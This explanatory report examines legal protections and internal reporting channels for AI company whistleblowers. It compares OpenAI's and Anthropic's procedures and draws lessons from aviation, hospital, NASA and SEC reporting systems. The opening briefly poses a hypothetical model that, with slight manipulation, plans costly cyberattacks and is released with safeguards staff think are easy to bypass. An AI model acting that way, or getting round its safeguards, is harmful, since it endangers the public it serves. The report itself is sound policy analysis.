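Bullock and Arnold describe a company whose new model, with a little manipulation, can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around. It is doubtful whether this breaks any law, so an employee who told a government agency about it might have no remedy if the company fired them.

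In the original example, the company also misrepresents its test results in public. Since 2026, SB 53 has made some false statements about catastrophic risk illegal, which narrows the gap slightly. The release could still be lawful if the company says nothing about the results and its framework does not forbid the release. The table compares the protection for an employee who reports such a release with that for one who reports a skipped test.

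| Law | Report of a test skipped in breach of the company's published framework | Report of a dangerous but lawful release |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Probably, for any employee | No |
| California SB 53 | Yes, for employees who work on safety risks | Only for those employees, and only above the catastrophic threshold |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Probably, once the RAISE Act is in force | Probably, if it endangers public health or safety |
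| EU Whistleblower Directive | Only if it also breaches EU law | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |

The cyberattack model falls below SB 53's billion-dollar threshold because the expected damage is only tens of millions. Even a very deadly risk can fall outside the act if it isn't one of the kinds the act lists. LawAI's example is a model that is extremely good at helping terrorists build and use conventional explosives. The draft LawAI analysed covered only a few kinds of danger, such as cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the final act has a similar list.

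Trade secret law has the same gap. Federal law grants immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who hands over confidential results about a danger that breaks no law may therefore be sued as well as fired.

None of the American laws in the table protects disclosures to journalists, and the federal bill would not protect disclosures to journalists or watchdog groups. Bullock and Arnold defend leaving these out, arguing that a broader law could let a disgruntled employee pass technical secrets to competitors. This limit means that insiders who go to the press depend almost entirely on staying anonymous.

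### Where the 95% figure comes from

AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. This figure doesn't measure how likely an employee who reports internally is to face retaliation, because it leaves out everyone who reported internally and came to no harm.

The 95% figure is hard to trace beyond AIWI, which attributes it to the SEC but does not give the number of cases, the years they cover or how the SEC identified them. AIWI next cites advice from the National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, so the figure may have reached AIWI through that group. Without the SEC's own count, the figure is best treated as a second-hand estimate.

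Even if the figure is exact, the level of risk could be almost anything. Suppose that 750 of 1,000 whistleblowers went to their employer first, the same 75% share as in the SEC's successful cases of 2021, and the other 250 went straight to someone outside the company.

| Total who suffered retaliation | Among the 750 who reported internally first | Among the 250 who went outside first |
|---|---|---|
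| 20 | 19 people, or 2.5% | 1 person, or 0.4% |
| 100 | 95 people, or 13% | 5 people, or 2% |
| 400 | 380 people, or 51% | 20 people, or 8% |

In every row, 95% of people who suffered retaliation had reported internally, but an internal reporter's risk of retaliation ranges from 2.5% to 51%. The ratio between the two groups is always about 6.3, which does appear to count against internal channels.

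That ratio is not reliable, because the 75% comes from successful tips and the 95% from retaliation cases, which involve different groups of people. If 95% of all whistleblowers had reported internally first, internal and external reporters would face the same risk. The SEC also rarely hears from people whose employers fixed the problem. If another 9,000 employees had reported internally, suffered no retaliation and never contacted the SEC, the risk for internal reporters in the middle row would fall from 13% to about 1% (95 out of 9,750), below the 2% for external reporters. That number is plausible, since NAVEX's customers alone received 2.37 million internal reports in 2025.

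The comparison also mixes up where people reported with whether the employer knew their names. A company cannot easily punish someone for a confidential report to the SEC, because the company does not know the report exists. The 95% figure does not separate named internal reports from anonymous ones, so it cannot be used to estimate the risk of using an anonymous hotline.

### Should insiders report internally first?

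The National Whistleblower Center advises "urgent caution" about using a company's internal channels, according to AIWI. AIWI describes the center's leader, Stephen Kohn, as a lawyer for SEC whistleblowers. A lawyer in that job will meet many people whose employers retaliated against them and few whose managers thanked them and fixed the problem, but his caution also has a solid legal basis.

In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at a company that owns data centres, had told senior managers about suspected violations of securities law, and the company fired him before he told the SEC. An older law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, protects employees of listed companies who report only internally,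 but it gives them much less time to file a complaint and does not double their lost pay as Dodd-Frank does.

Employees also have a financial incentive to report outside the company. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. By mid-2025 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, an average of about $5 million each. The US Department of Justice runs a similar programme but pays only for information it does not already have. Debevoise points out that an employee who starts by telling the company therefore risks someone else reaching the department first. These rewards have become less certain, as SEC awards fell steeply to $60 million in its 2025 financial year.

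Both arguments are much weaker for AI safety. The SEC protects investors, so it can act if a company misleads them about a failed safety test, but not because the model is dangerous. Unlike Dodd-Frank, California law protects employees even if they report lawbreaking only to their employer, so the Supreme Court's ruling may make no difference to a California engineer who reports a skipped safety test.

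The main argument for internal reporting is that the company can act fastest. If an engineer learns on Tuesday that a required test was skipped for a release planned for Friday, a manager can postpone the release the same day, while an outside authority would first have to understand what the test was for. AIWI also argues that good internal systems catch problems early, which fits Stubben and Welch's finding that companies with heavily used systems faced fewer lawsuits.

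An internal report is also less likely to break a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni over their handling of sensitive information, and two of them say the company objected to their contact with outside safety groups. An employee who reports a concern to the company's own hotline avoids that accusation.

The case for reporting outside the company is strongest when the people who would receive an internal report made the decision in question or might destroy evidence. Otherwise, an insider can get legal advice, then report internally and go to an authority if nothing happens. The EU Directive encourages internal reporting where the company can deal with the problem and the reporter sees no risk of retaliation, but it also protects people who go straight to an authority.

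An anonymous internal report can let the company act quickly while giving the employee some protection from punishment, but it makes a later lawsuit harder because the employee has to prove they sent it. Using the access code to log in to the two-way inbox with a lawyer present can help, because it shows that the employee controls the account behind the report and when the report arrived. The employee would still need other evidence that the company had identified them before it dismissed them.

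## Who handles an anonymous report, and will they act on it?

Reporting inside the company is worth the risk to an insider only if the people who read the report are able and willing to act on it. How OpenAI handles a report depends largely on whether it treats the report as misconduct or as a safety concern. Anthropic's anonymous channel covers only breaches of one particular policy.

### Two procedures at OpenAI

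Suppose an OpenAI engineer reports through the Integrity Line that a model failed a safety test and that the company will release it on Friday anyway. The compliance team, which runs the line, reads the report. The January 2026 policy, which appears to be the latest version, lets the team handle it in two very different ways.

If the report alleges misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge it within two business days. The company checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to an investigation team, which gathers documents, interviews people and decides whether anyone broke a law or a company policy. The investigator then settles the outcome with "the appropriate manager". The reporter should get an update within 30 days. The board's Audit Committee may hear about serious allegations.

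If the report raises an AI safety concern, the compliance team reviews it with experts on the subject. The team can close the matter or pass it to senior leadership, to the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that reviews dangerous capabilities) or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI tells staff that this review is not a formal investigation. It promises to follow up with anonymous reporters and tell them when the review ends. The policy sets the two-day and 30-day targets only for misconduct, though the compliance team may also keep to them for safety concerns.

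The review is also narrower than the engineer probably had in mind. It checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If the people in charge of the release never saw the failed test, the review could get the result to them before Friday. But if they saw it and judged the risk acceptable, the compliance team can close the concern, even if the engineer thinks that judgment was bad.

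This limit is reasonable because somebody has to make the final decision, and compliance staff usually know less about a model than the people who built and tested it. But it means the procedure works much better when decision-makers are unaware of a risk than when they know about it and recklessly go ahead.

The same missing test can count as a safety concern or as misconduct. OpenAI lists failure to follow its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but breaches of the law and intentional breaches of its AI safety policies as misconduct. So a forgotten test would lead to a review, while a deliberately skipped one should lead to an investigation. The engineer often can't know which happened. Under SB 53, though, even an accidental omission may break the law, which would make it misconduct. An engineer who wants an investigation should therefore name the rule the company broke and mention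 any sign that someone broke it knowingly.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic sends anonymous reports to its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, held that role when Anthropic published its reporting policy in December 2025. A report about the officer's behaviour would go to the company's president instead, according to AIWI.

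The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July gives staff more choice. They can send a report to the officer or to at least one executive who does not work under the officer. If the report is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic still listed this version as current on 2 December 2026.

Anthropic promises more action on safety concerns than OpenAI does. It says it will investigate every report promptly, correct any breach it confirms, and keep a record of the report and the findings. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate, and is told promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. About once a year, an outside reviewer assesses whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures.

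These promises cover only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which now commits Anthropic to less. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow if other companies don't. It also describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments.

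Many of the remaining firm commitments concern procedure. For example, Anthropic has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and explain why it thinks the benefits justify those risks. If it stops using a safeguard described in one of these reports, it has to track and disclose any noteworthy change. An employee who discovers that the company dropped a safeguard and concealed this could report a breach, but often couldn't if they just think Anthropic is openly accepting too much risk.

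The Responsible Scaling Officer also has conflicting duties. The officer approves decisions to develop and release models, interprets the policy, and receives reports that somebody has broken it. Staff who file a report about a release will therefore often be questioning a decision the officer approved. It is unclear whether Anthropic would treat such a report as one about the officer's conduct, which would bring in a board member. Staff who don't want the officer to read their report can choose the other executive.

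### When the report is about top leadership

Now suppose the engineer has evidence that the chief executive knew about the failed test and ordered staff to leave it out of the published results.

OpenAI's policy describes no separate route for such a report. The conflict check in misconduct cases should keep accused people away from the investigation, but the policy doesn't specify who would replace them, or who "the appropriate manager" would be for the chief executive. The board is the obvious answer, but the engineer would have to guess. At Barclays, the compliance team gave the chief executive, Jes Staley, the right advice about an anonymous letter, but he bypassed them.

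Anthropic's rule about including a board member applies to reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer but not to those about the chief executive. To report the chief executive, the engineer could choose the executive who does not work under the officer, but that person may well work under the chief executive. Even when the rule applies, the board member does not have to be independent of management. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and has sat on the board. Sending a report about the officer to her alone could satisfy both the December 2025 policy and the newer rule.

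Neither company appears to have publicly committed to sending such a report to someone the chief executive cannot overrule, though either may do so in practice. The engineer could use the anonymous inbox to ask who would read a complaint about the chief executive, without mentioning any facts of the case. If the answer is not an independent director or an outside investigator, the California attorney general is probably a better place to send this kind of evidence.

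### What AIWI found in OpenAI's policy

AIWI and a group of specialists in whistleblowing and employment law reviewed OpenAI's original three-page policy from 2024, and AIWI gave the company 13 recommendations. OpenAI later replaced that policy with a 13-page version, which AIWI assessed in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). In this preliminary assessment, AIWI judged that the new version at least partly met eight of the recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical, and called it the most comprehensive policy that any frontier AI company had published.

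The score shows progress, but AIWI assessed a document, not how well the system works. The score also combines recommendations that OpenAI had met substantially with those it had met in part. AIWI did not claim credit for the changes, since OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived.

AIWI named three major improvements at OpenAI. The compliance team now has a central role, which reduces the company lawyers' control over reports. Safety concerns have their own category, with examples. OpenAI has set times for acknowledging reports and updating the people who sent them, but those times are in its procedure for misconduct, so they offer less to someone worried about a dangerous model.

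AIWI's remaining objections are about whether anyone can hold the compliance team to account. The policy does not specify how independent the team is from the legal department, human resources and senior executives. A reporter who disagrees with the outcome has no appeal and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI also does not commit to measuring how well the system works or to regularly informing the board, staff or public about its use. If a dispute reaches court, the company might claim legal privilege to withhold its discussions of the report from the employee.

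AIWI warned that well-informed insiders may avoid the channel unless OpenAI fixes these problems, especially when reporting senior leaders or catastrophic risks. This is a prediction by specialists who did not survey OpenAI's staff. The lack of an appeal probably matters most for safety concerns, because the compliance team can close a safety report without deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

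### What California requires of a channel

California law sets a minimum for how companies handle some of these reports. *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) requires every large frontier developer to provide "a reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

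The process must accept good-faith reports that the company's activities present a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any the reporter has accused of wrongdoing.

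This exception would help the engineer with evidence against the chief executive only if the report alleges wrongdoing by the chief executive. If it describes only a bad release decision, the chief executive could receive it in the next quarterly briefing. The briefings make it harder for one department to bury a report, but even when the exception applies, the other officers would see it, and some of them may know enough about the project to recognise who wrote it.

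| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concern | Anthropic: breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy | SB 53: minimum for covered reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | Compliance, if sent through the Integrity Line | Compliance, if sent through the Integrity Line | Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive | The company chooses |
| What happens | Investigation of credible allegations | Review with experts, "not considered a formal investigation" | Prompt investigation | A "reasonable" process |
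| What the reporter hears | Acknowledgement in 2 business days and an update within 30 days, as targets | Follow-up, and notice when the review ends | No schedule in the Responsible Scaling Policy | Monthly updates |
| When directors hear | Depends on seriousness | If Compliance escalates it | Quarterly, and promptly for confirmed material risks | Quarterly, except for any who are accused |

Under the act, only employees who work on safety risks have a right to this process. OpenAI lets all its staff use the Integrity Line for safety concerns, which AIWI praised as an example for other companies. But AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy does not mention monthly updates, quarterly briefings or a separate route for reports about senior leaders. OpenAI must follow the act's rules even if its policy omits them, but an employee who reads only the policy would not know what to expect.

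The company also may not have to investigate at all. California's act requires monthly updates on "the large frontier developer's investigation" but sets no standard for one and no deadline for finishing it. OpenAI says its review of safety concerns is not a formal investigation. A court might accept that review because the act does not require a formal investigation, or it might decide that a reasonable process has to establish the facts.

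Enforcement is also weak. The act's fines of up to $1 million cover failures such as not publishing a safety framework or not following a published one, but they don't cover breaches of the rules for the anonymous process. An employee can sue over those breaches, and a court may make the company pay the legal fees of an employee who wins. But someone who reports anonymously and receives no monthly updates would probably have to give up that anonymity to sue.

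### Why companies prefer an open discussion

OpenAI asks staff to raise safety concerns during ordinary research and product work where they can, because judging those concerns can be "a high context endeavor". This position is often right, though it is also convenient for a company that would rather not receive anonymous complaints.

Suppose the engineer's failed test had a bug, and the model passed when another team ran a corrected version. A colleague could explain this in five minutes in an open discussion. If the engineer reported anonymously, the compliance team would first have to work out which test the engineer meant, find someone who knew its history, and post a question in the inbox. In NAVEX's data from other industries, most anonymous reporters never returned to the system, so many of these questions probably go unanswered.

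Open criticism can also reach people who might not see an anonymous report. When Anthropic drafts a report on the risks of its models, it asks staff for comments on weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive these comments before they decide. The board receives them afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint some of Anthropic's directors. Commenting on the draft is probably a better route than the anonymous channel for an employee who thinks a test was badly designed.

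The argument fails when people are afraid to speak up or have already done so without result. OpenAI acknowledges this by offering the Integrity Line to staff who feel uncomfortable with the normal channels or think an issue needs more attention. An anonymous report can also be specific. The engineer can name the test, the model version and the rule that required a pass, and say what would prove the concern wrong, such as a later run with a corrected test. The compliance team could check all of this without knowing who wrote the report, although the details may narrow down who could have written it.

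### Do investigators believe anonymous reports?

The best-known experiment on this question comes from corporate accounting. Hunton and Rose (2011), in the *Journal of Management Studies*, presented a whistleblowing allegation to members of audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's accounts. They reported that directors found the allegation less credible and assigned fewer resources to investigating it when it was anonymous, and also when it threatened their own reputations.

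The finding is plausible, but it should carry little weight. In 2014, Bentley University concluded that James Hunton, a former professor there, had committed research misconduct in two other papers, and journals later retracted more than 30 of his publications. Anyone who wants to rely on the experiment would need an independent replication.

Company records show a similar pattern but are hard to interpret. NAVEX's yearly benchmarks have long shown that its customers confirm a smaller share of anonymous reports than of named ones. Investigators may try less hard on anonymous reports, or those reports may contain less evidence and come from people who don't return to answer questions. A company could separate these explanations by removing the names from a random sample of named reports before investigators decide which ones to pursue. If investigators then pursued a smaller share of these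 than of the reports that kept their names, the missing names would be the reason.

Investigators have good reason to be cautious about anonymous allegations, because they cannot judge the author's expertise or ask colleagues whether the author has a grudge. This matters a lot for a claim such as "my manager threatened me", which may depend on one person's word, but much less for a missing safety test, because investigators can check whether the company has a record of the test. If an AI company's staff report safety problems as rarely as employees in other industries do, the company would also receive few enough reports to check every one.

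### Silence because nothing would change

Some people who trust the technology and expect no punishment still don't report, because they think it would be pointless. Researchers call this futility, and better encryption does not reduce it. If an engineer thinks a report has no chance of changing a release, even a 1% risk of exposure is too high.

In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees from various industries about problems at work that they had not raised with their bosses. About a quarter said one reason was that speaking up would make no difference, and roughly as many mentioned fear of retaliation. The sample was small, and most of the problems were ordinary, such as a colleague's poor performance.

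In 2010, the Merit Systems Protection Board, a federal agency, ran a much larger survey of US government employees. It concluded in *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) that whether the employer would act on a report mattered more to people than fear of consequences for themselves. But respondents were saying what they thought would influence them, and fear may matter more when the danger is real. Federal staff are also harder to fire than most employees of AI companies, who may therefore worry more about their jobs.

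Nobody has published comparable figures for AI companies. Beri and Baker's sample consists of famous whistleblowers from other fields, so it excludes people who stayed quiet because of such doubts.

Whether such doubts are justified at an AI company depends partly on what the people who read the report have the power to do. If the report concerns a release planned for Friday, a monthly update would come too late, and an acknowledgement after two business days might too. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, and so could withhold approval on the day the report arrives. This power makes the officer a poor judge of complaints about past decisions, but it is very useful here. OpenAI's policy gives its compliance team no power to delay a release, so the team would have to persuade someone else to do it before Friday. OpenAI could let the team hold a release for two days, long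 enough to look for the test result, whenever a report identifies a required test that is missing.

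## How have reporting systems in other fields won or lost trust?

In the 1970s, American pilots distrusted their regulator for much the same reasons that AI insiders may distrust a company hotline. They expected it to punish them and suspected it of hiding inconvenient findings. Within a few years, thousands of them were reporting their own mistakes to a government office. The evidence on how that happened, and on why similar systems did less well, comes from aviation, hospitals, a space agency and finance. None of it comes from AI companies.

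### The programme that pilots rejected

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* recounts that the United crew reported the mistake through the airline's new internal programme and United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

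The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the rules for US aviation and punishes people who break them, opened a national reporting programme in April 1975. Most aviation organisations opposed it. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traces their distrust partly to an earlier FAA study of near-collisions. The organisations had supplied information for the study and believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data. The FAA had also run a scheme for reporting near misses from 1968 to 1971. After about a year, it withdrew its promise not to punish reporters, and it then received so few reports that it ended the scheme.

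The FAA decided that its power to punish would discourage people from reporting, so it asked NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA is a research agency with no power over a pilot's licence, and its scientists were already studying human error in flying. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began on 15 April 1976 with FAA funding. Organisations of pilots, controllers and aircraft owners agreed to recommend it after winning two changes that kept airline names and aircraft makes and models out of the database. Industry representatives also sat on a committee that advised NASA.

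Reports increased roughly tenfold. The FAA appears to have offered to waive punishment in 1975 too, so the waiver alone probably does not explain the increase. NASA's arrival and the organisations' support came at the same time, so nobody can now say how much each contributed.

### How NASA removes the name

A report to ASRS starts out confidential and becomes anonymous a few days later. The paper form had a detachable strip that identified the reporter. Eisenbraun describes what happened to it in the early years:

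1. A lawyer or pilot working for NASA checked whether the report described a crime or an accident. NASA sent those reports on to the Justice Department or the accident investigators with the name attached.
2. An analyst read the rest and telephoned the reporter if anything was unclear.
3. The analyst removed the strip and blotted out anything else that might identify the reporter, usually aiming to finish within 72 hours of the report's arrival.
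4. NASA sent the strip back to the reporter as proof of having filed.
5. The text went into a database, and NASA destroyed the original after 45 days.

A report is much easier to follow up when the operator keeps the reporter's name for three days. In 1979, about 16% of reports needed a telephone call, and analysts reached roughly 70% of those reporters. In NAVEX's data on company hotlines, only 31% of anonymous reporters ever logged back in. The two figures measure different things, but a telephone number is evidently more reliable than an inbox that the reporter has to remember to open. The reporter has to trust the operator only for those three days, because after that the operator no longer has a name to leak.

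An independent channel for AI insiders could copy this procedure, but concealing identities in the published version would be harder. ASRS reports replace airport names with "ZZZ", according to *Safety through confidentiality*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. This hides the airport because many crews at many airports make similar mistakes. If an AI channel published a report that "Company ZZZ" had released a model without testing it for cyberattacks, everyone who knew about the missing test would recognise the company.

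### A reward for reporting

The returned strip could save a pilot from a fine or a suspended licence. At first, one report protected everyone involved in an incident. The FAA had 45 days to ask NASA whether anyone had filed, and if somebody had, the agency dropped the case. This protection did not cover accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

In March 1979, FAA head Langhorne Bond announced he would abolish the waiver. He said it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the agency completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule. John Burton, who chaired the congressional subcommittee overseeing the FAA, replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not check with NASA in time.

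Bond's plan would have kept the reports themselves secret from the FAA. The president of the main pilots' union nevertheless warned that nobody would describe an incident in detail "and then have the FAA build a case against him". Pilots distrusted the agency so much that they misread the promise of secrecy, which it was keeping. Staff who have lost trust in their AI company could misread a well-drafted policy in the same way.

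The two sides compromised. The waiver would protect only the person who filed the report, and only if they filed within ten days and had no earlier violation on record since the programme began. The FAA could still record a violation but would not impose a penalty. The ten-day limit still applies, and the FAA may not ask NASA for information that might reveal who was involved.

### Growth that trust only partly explains

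NASA's designers expected their aviation safety reporting system to receive about 2,000 reports a year. The figures below come from Eisenbraun, from *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), and from two accounts by Linda Connell, who directed the system until 2018: *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* and *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2016). The last row is an average calculated from NASA's cumulative totals of 558,000 reports in about 2002 and 1.3 million in 2016.

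| Period | Reports a year |
|---|---|
| 1976–1979 | About 5,500 |
| 1997 | About 32,000 |
| Early 2000s | About 38,000 |
| 2002–2016 | About 52,000 |

Some of this growth has little to do with trust. After 1979, each crew member had to file separately to be safe from punishment, so one incident could produce two or three reports, as Eisenbraun predicted. Air traffic also grew. Airlines set up their own reporting programmes, most of which supported sharing their data with NASA. AOPA acknowledges that pilots sometimes file out of concern for safety and sometimes to gain immunity.

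Some evidence suggests that immunity was not the main motive for reporting in the early years. In a sample of the FAA's enquiries to NASA in 1978, fewer than 6% matched a report, so most people under suspicion had not used the protection. Pilots may still have filed as a precaution after mistakes that the FAA never noticed.

ASRS has also kept its promise of confidentiality for an unusually long time. NASA had no breach in its first 17,000 reports, and it says on its current web page, *Patient Safety Reporting System*, that the aviation system has never violated a reporter's confidentiality since 1976. This is NASA's own claim, but a serious breach would be hard to hide. If the FAA used a pilot's own report to punish them, the pilot would know, and so would the union before long. By contrast, an AI insider who is passed over for promotion after an anonymous report may never find out why.

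Pilots could also see that somebody read the reports. By about 2002, NASA was mailing a monthly bulletin of lessons to more than 80,000 people and had issued around 4,000 safety alerts. In one early case, a controller at Las Vegas cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet on a moonless night, in an area where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. It was the second such report, and NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures.

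Bond said his regional directors all agreed that ASRS had taught them nothing significant. NASA also can't make anyone fix a problem, and Connell explains that ASRS stays out of decisions about corrective action to protect its neutrality. An operator without that power is a poor choice for an insider trying to stop a release planned for Friday, even if it is the easiest one to trust.

### What AI companies could borrow from aviation

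The aviation model fits ordinary mistakes at AI companies quite well, such as running a safety test on the wrong version of a model or leaving a gap in the barrier around a test environment. Other companies probably make similar mistakes and could learn from reports of these. When Anthropic corrected what it had told METR about pressure on a model's written reasoning, a shared bulletin could have prompted every developer to check its own training.

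The model of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is poorly suited to reporting a serious, deliberate decision. If executives knowingly skip a test, there may be only a dozen witnesses and no similar reports to help conceal who came forward. ASRS never offered confidentiality for that kind of evidence, since NASA passed reports of crimes to prosecutors with the reporter's name attached.

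The offer of immunity is also hard to transfer. The FAA could waive penalties because it imposed them. AI insiders mostly fear that their employer will dismiss or sue them, and a regulator cannot prevent that by waiving its own penalties. The company would have to make a binding promise not to retaliate, or a law would have to forbid it. Internal programmes at US airlines offer one model for such a promise. They are generally based on an agreement between the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA, but most AI staff have no union to negotiate one.

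Employers can also refuse to take part. NASA runs a reporting system for railways under agreements between the regulator and individual companies. A plan to extend it to the whole industry failed after nearly two years of talks. The Rail Passengers Association, which joined the talks and supported the plan, says the unions were enthusiastic and the railway companies resisted. The companies may see it differently. A voluntary scheme for AI would also depend on employers' consent.

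### The same design in veterans' hospitals

In May 2000, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs one of the country's largest hospital systems, agreed to pay NASA to build a version of ASRS for medicine. Nextgov's *Diagnosing errors at VA* (2000) put the cost at $8.2 million for a prototype by 2003. The Patient Safety Reporting System opened to VA hospitals nationwide in April 2002. As it did for ASRS, NASA received the reports, removed the names and published newsletters about what it learned.

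Neither NASA nor the VA appears to have published how many reports NASA's system received or why the arrangement with the VA ended. The January 2009 version of *Confidential Reporting Systems*, a page from the VA's patient safety centre (NCPS), gives a total of 427,900 safety reports for the VA's own internal system. It gives no total for NASA's, which it describes as a "safety valve" for reports that staff would not make elsewhere. NASA now offers the service to hospitals by prior arrangement, and its page does not mention the VA. The lack of published figures suggests low use, but such a system can be worth having even if few people need it.

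Low awareness was an early obstacle for the NASA system. For *VA Patient Safety Program* (2004), the US Government Accountability Office interviewed 81 randomly chosen doctors and nurses at four VA hospitals. Only 51% had heard of the NASA system, including those who recognised it after the interviewer explained it, while 75% knew what a "close call" was, meaning an error caught before it harmed a patient. The system had been open nationwide for only a year or two, so 51% may be a respectable start.

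Among the four hospitals, more knowledge of the VA's safety programme did not always come with more trust. At one, staff knew the programme moderately well but had the lowest trust, and many feared punishment. At another, staff knew the least about the programme but their trust was close to the highest. A publicity campaign could help the second hospital but would probably do little for the first.

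Leaders seemed able to change behaviour quickly. Staff at one hospital had rarely reported close calls, but they made 240 such reports in the six months after its leaders declared patient safety a priority and introduced a simple reward scheme. This count of internal reports had no comparison group, so something else may have contributed. Many staff at all four hospitals still never heard what became of their reports, and one doctor asked for a yearly list of the changes that resulted from them.

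NASA's design also seems to have lost its main incentive when it was adapted for hospitals. Federal law kept reports to the VA system out of lawsuits, but neither agency describes it as offering a waiver of discipline like the one pilots had. A nurse who wanted a hazard fixed could tell the hospital's own safety manager, who was closer to the problem. AI companies resemble the hospitals more than the airlines in that their staff already have several internal routes, and no outside operator can offer them immunity from discipline by their employer. A new independent channel will therefore probably start slowly unless it offers something the internal routes lack.

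### One or two reports a month at NASA

NASA may be the closest match to an AI company. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, the agency set up a system for its staff and contractors to report hazards. An independent contractor receives the reports on paper or through an internal website. NASA does not accept them by telephone or email because it could not guarantee anonymity.

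Like an AI company, NASA employs technical specialists who may see a rare and very serious danger. An audit SpaceNews published found that NASA's reporting system processed one or two reports a month over 35 months. NASA has roughly 18,000 employees, so at the same rate an AI company of 5,000 would receive three to seven reports a year, and fewer if the calculation included NASA's contractors.

The agency was paying more than $9,500 a month, or between about $4,750 and $9,500 per report. The auditors criticised the type of contract as poor value, but the cost would be trivial if a single report prevented the loss of a spacecraft. The same reasoning applies to a channel for reporting dangerous AI models, so its operator needs funding that does not depend on how many reports it receives.

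### Paying for tips at the SEC

The SEC handles reports in which one person accuses an employer of deliberate wrongdoing, which ASRS was not built for. Its whistleblower programme dates from 2010 and offers awards of 10% to 30%. Beri and Baker report that it had recovered more than $4 billion in penalties by 2023.

Anyone can send the SEC an anonymous tip, but an anonymous person who wants an award must file through a lawyer. The lawyer checks the client's identity, keeps a signed copy of the form and submits the tip without the client's name. Investigators then send their questions to the lawyer, who can warn the client if an answer might reveal their identity. The client can remain anonymous until the SEC needs their name to pay an award. Like a two-way inbox, this arrangement lets investigators and the client exchange messages, with the advantage that the lawyer is paid to check for them.

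The SEC had an earlier programme, begun in 1989, that paid for tips about insider trading. The agency's inspector general found in 2010 that the programme had paid five people a total of $159,537 in two decades. Few people inside or outside the agency knew much about it. According to the SEC's annual reports, the new programme received about 3,000 tips in 2012, its first full financial year, and the number rose to about 5,200 in 2019, about 12,200 in 2021 and nearly 25,000 in 2024. Beri and Baker note that other whistleblower programmes have also started slowly, possibly because people had not heard of them.

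A rise in tips does not necessarily mean that trust has grown. Two people sent more than 14,000 of the 2024 tips, and without them the total would have been about 11,000, lower than in 2021.

Money and publicity explain part of the earlier growth in tips. The first award, in 2012, was about $50,000. In 2020, the SEC announced one of $114 million, which made headlines and gave lawyers who work for a share of the award a strong reason to advertise. The Supreme Court's 2018 *Digital Realty* ruling also gave employees a legal reason to file with the SEC, whether or not they trusted it. Tips rose by about 18% that financial year. The large jump in 2021 came during the pandemic, when many people were working from home and financial markets were booming. Trust may have grown too, but the yearly totals don't show how much it contributed.

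At AI companies, as at the firms the SEC polices, a few insiders may hold the only evidence of a serious breach. But the SEC's rewards would be much harder to reproduce. California's SB 53 offers no award, and even 30% of its largest fine would be only $300,000, compared with the nearly $2 million in shares that Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI. The engineer in the earlier example, with an expected loss of $100,000, would need at least a one-in-three chance of receiving that award to break even. A programme for AI would need larger fines, or a fund that pays fixed awards for valuable reports regardless of the penalty.

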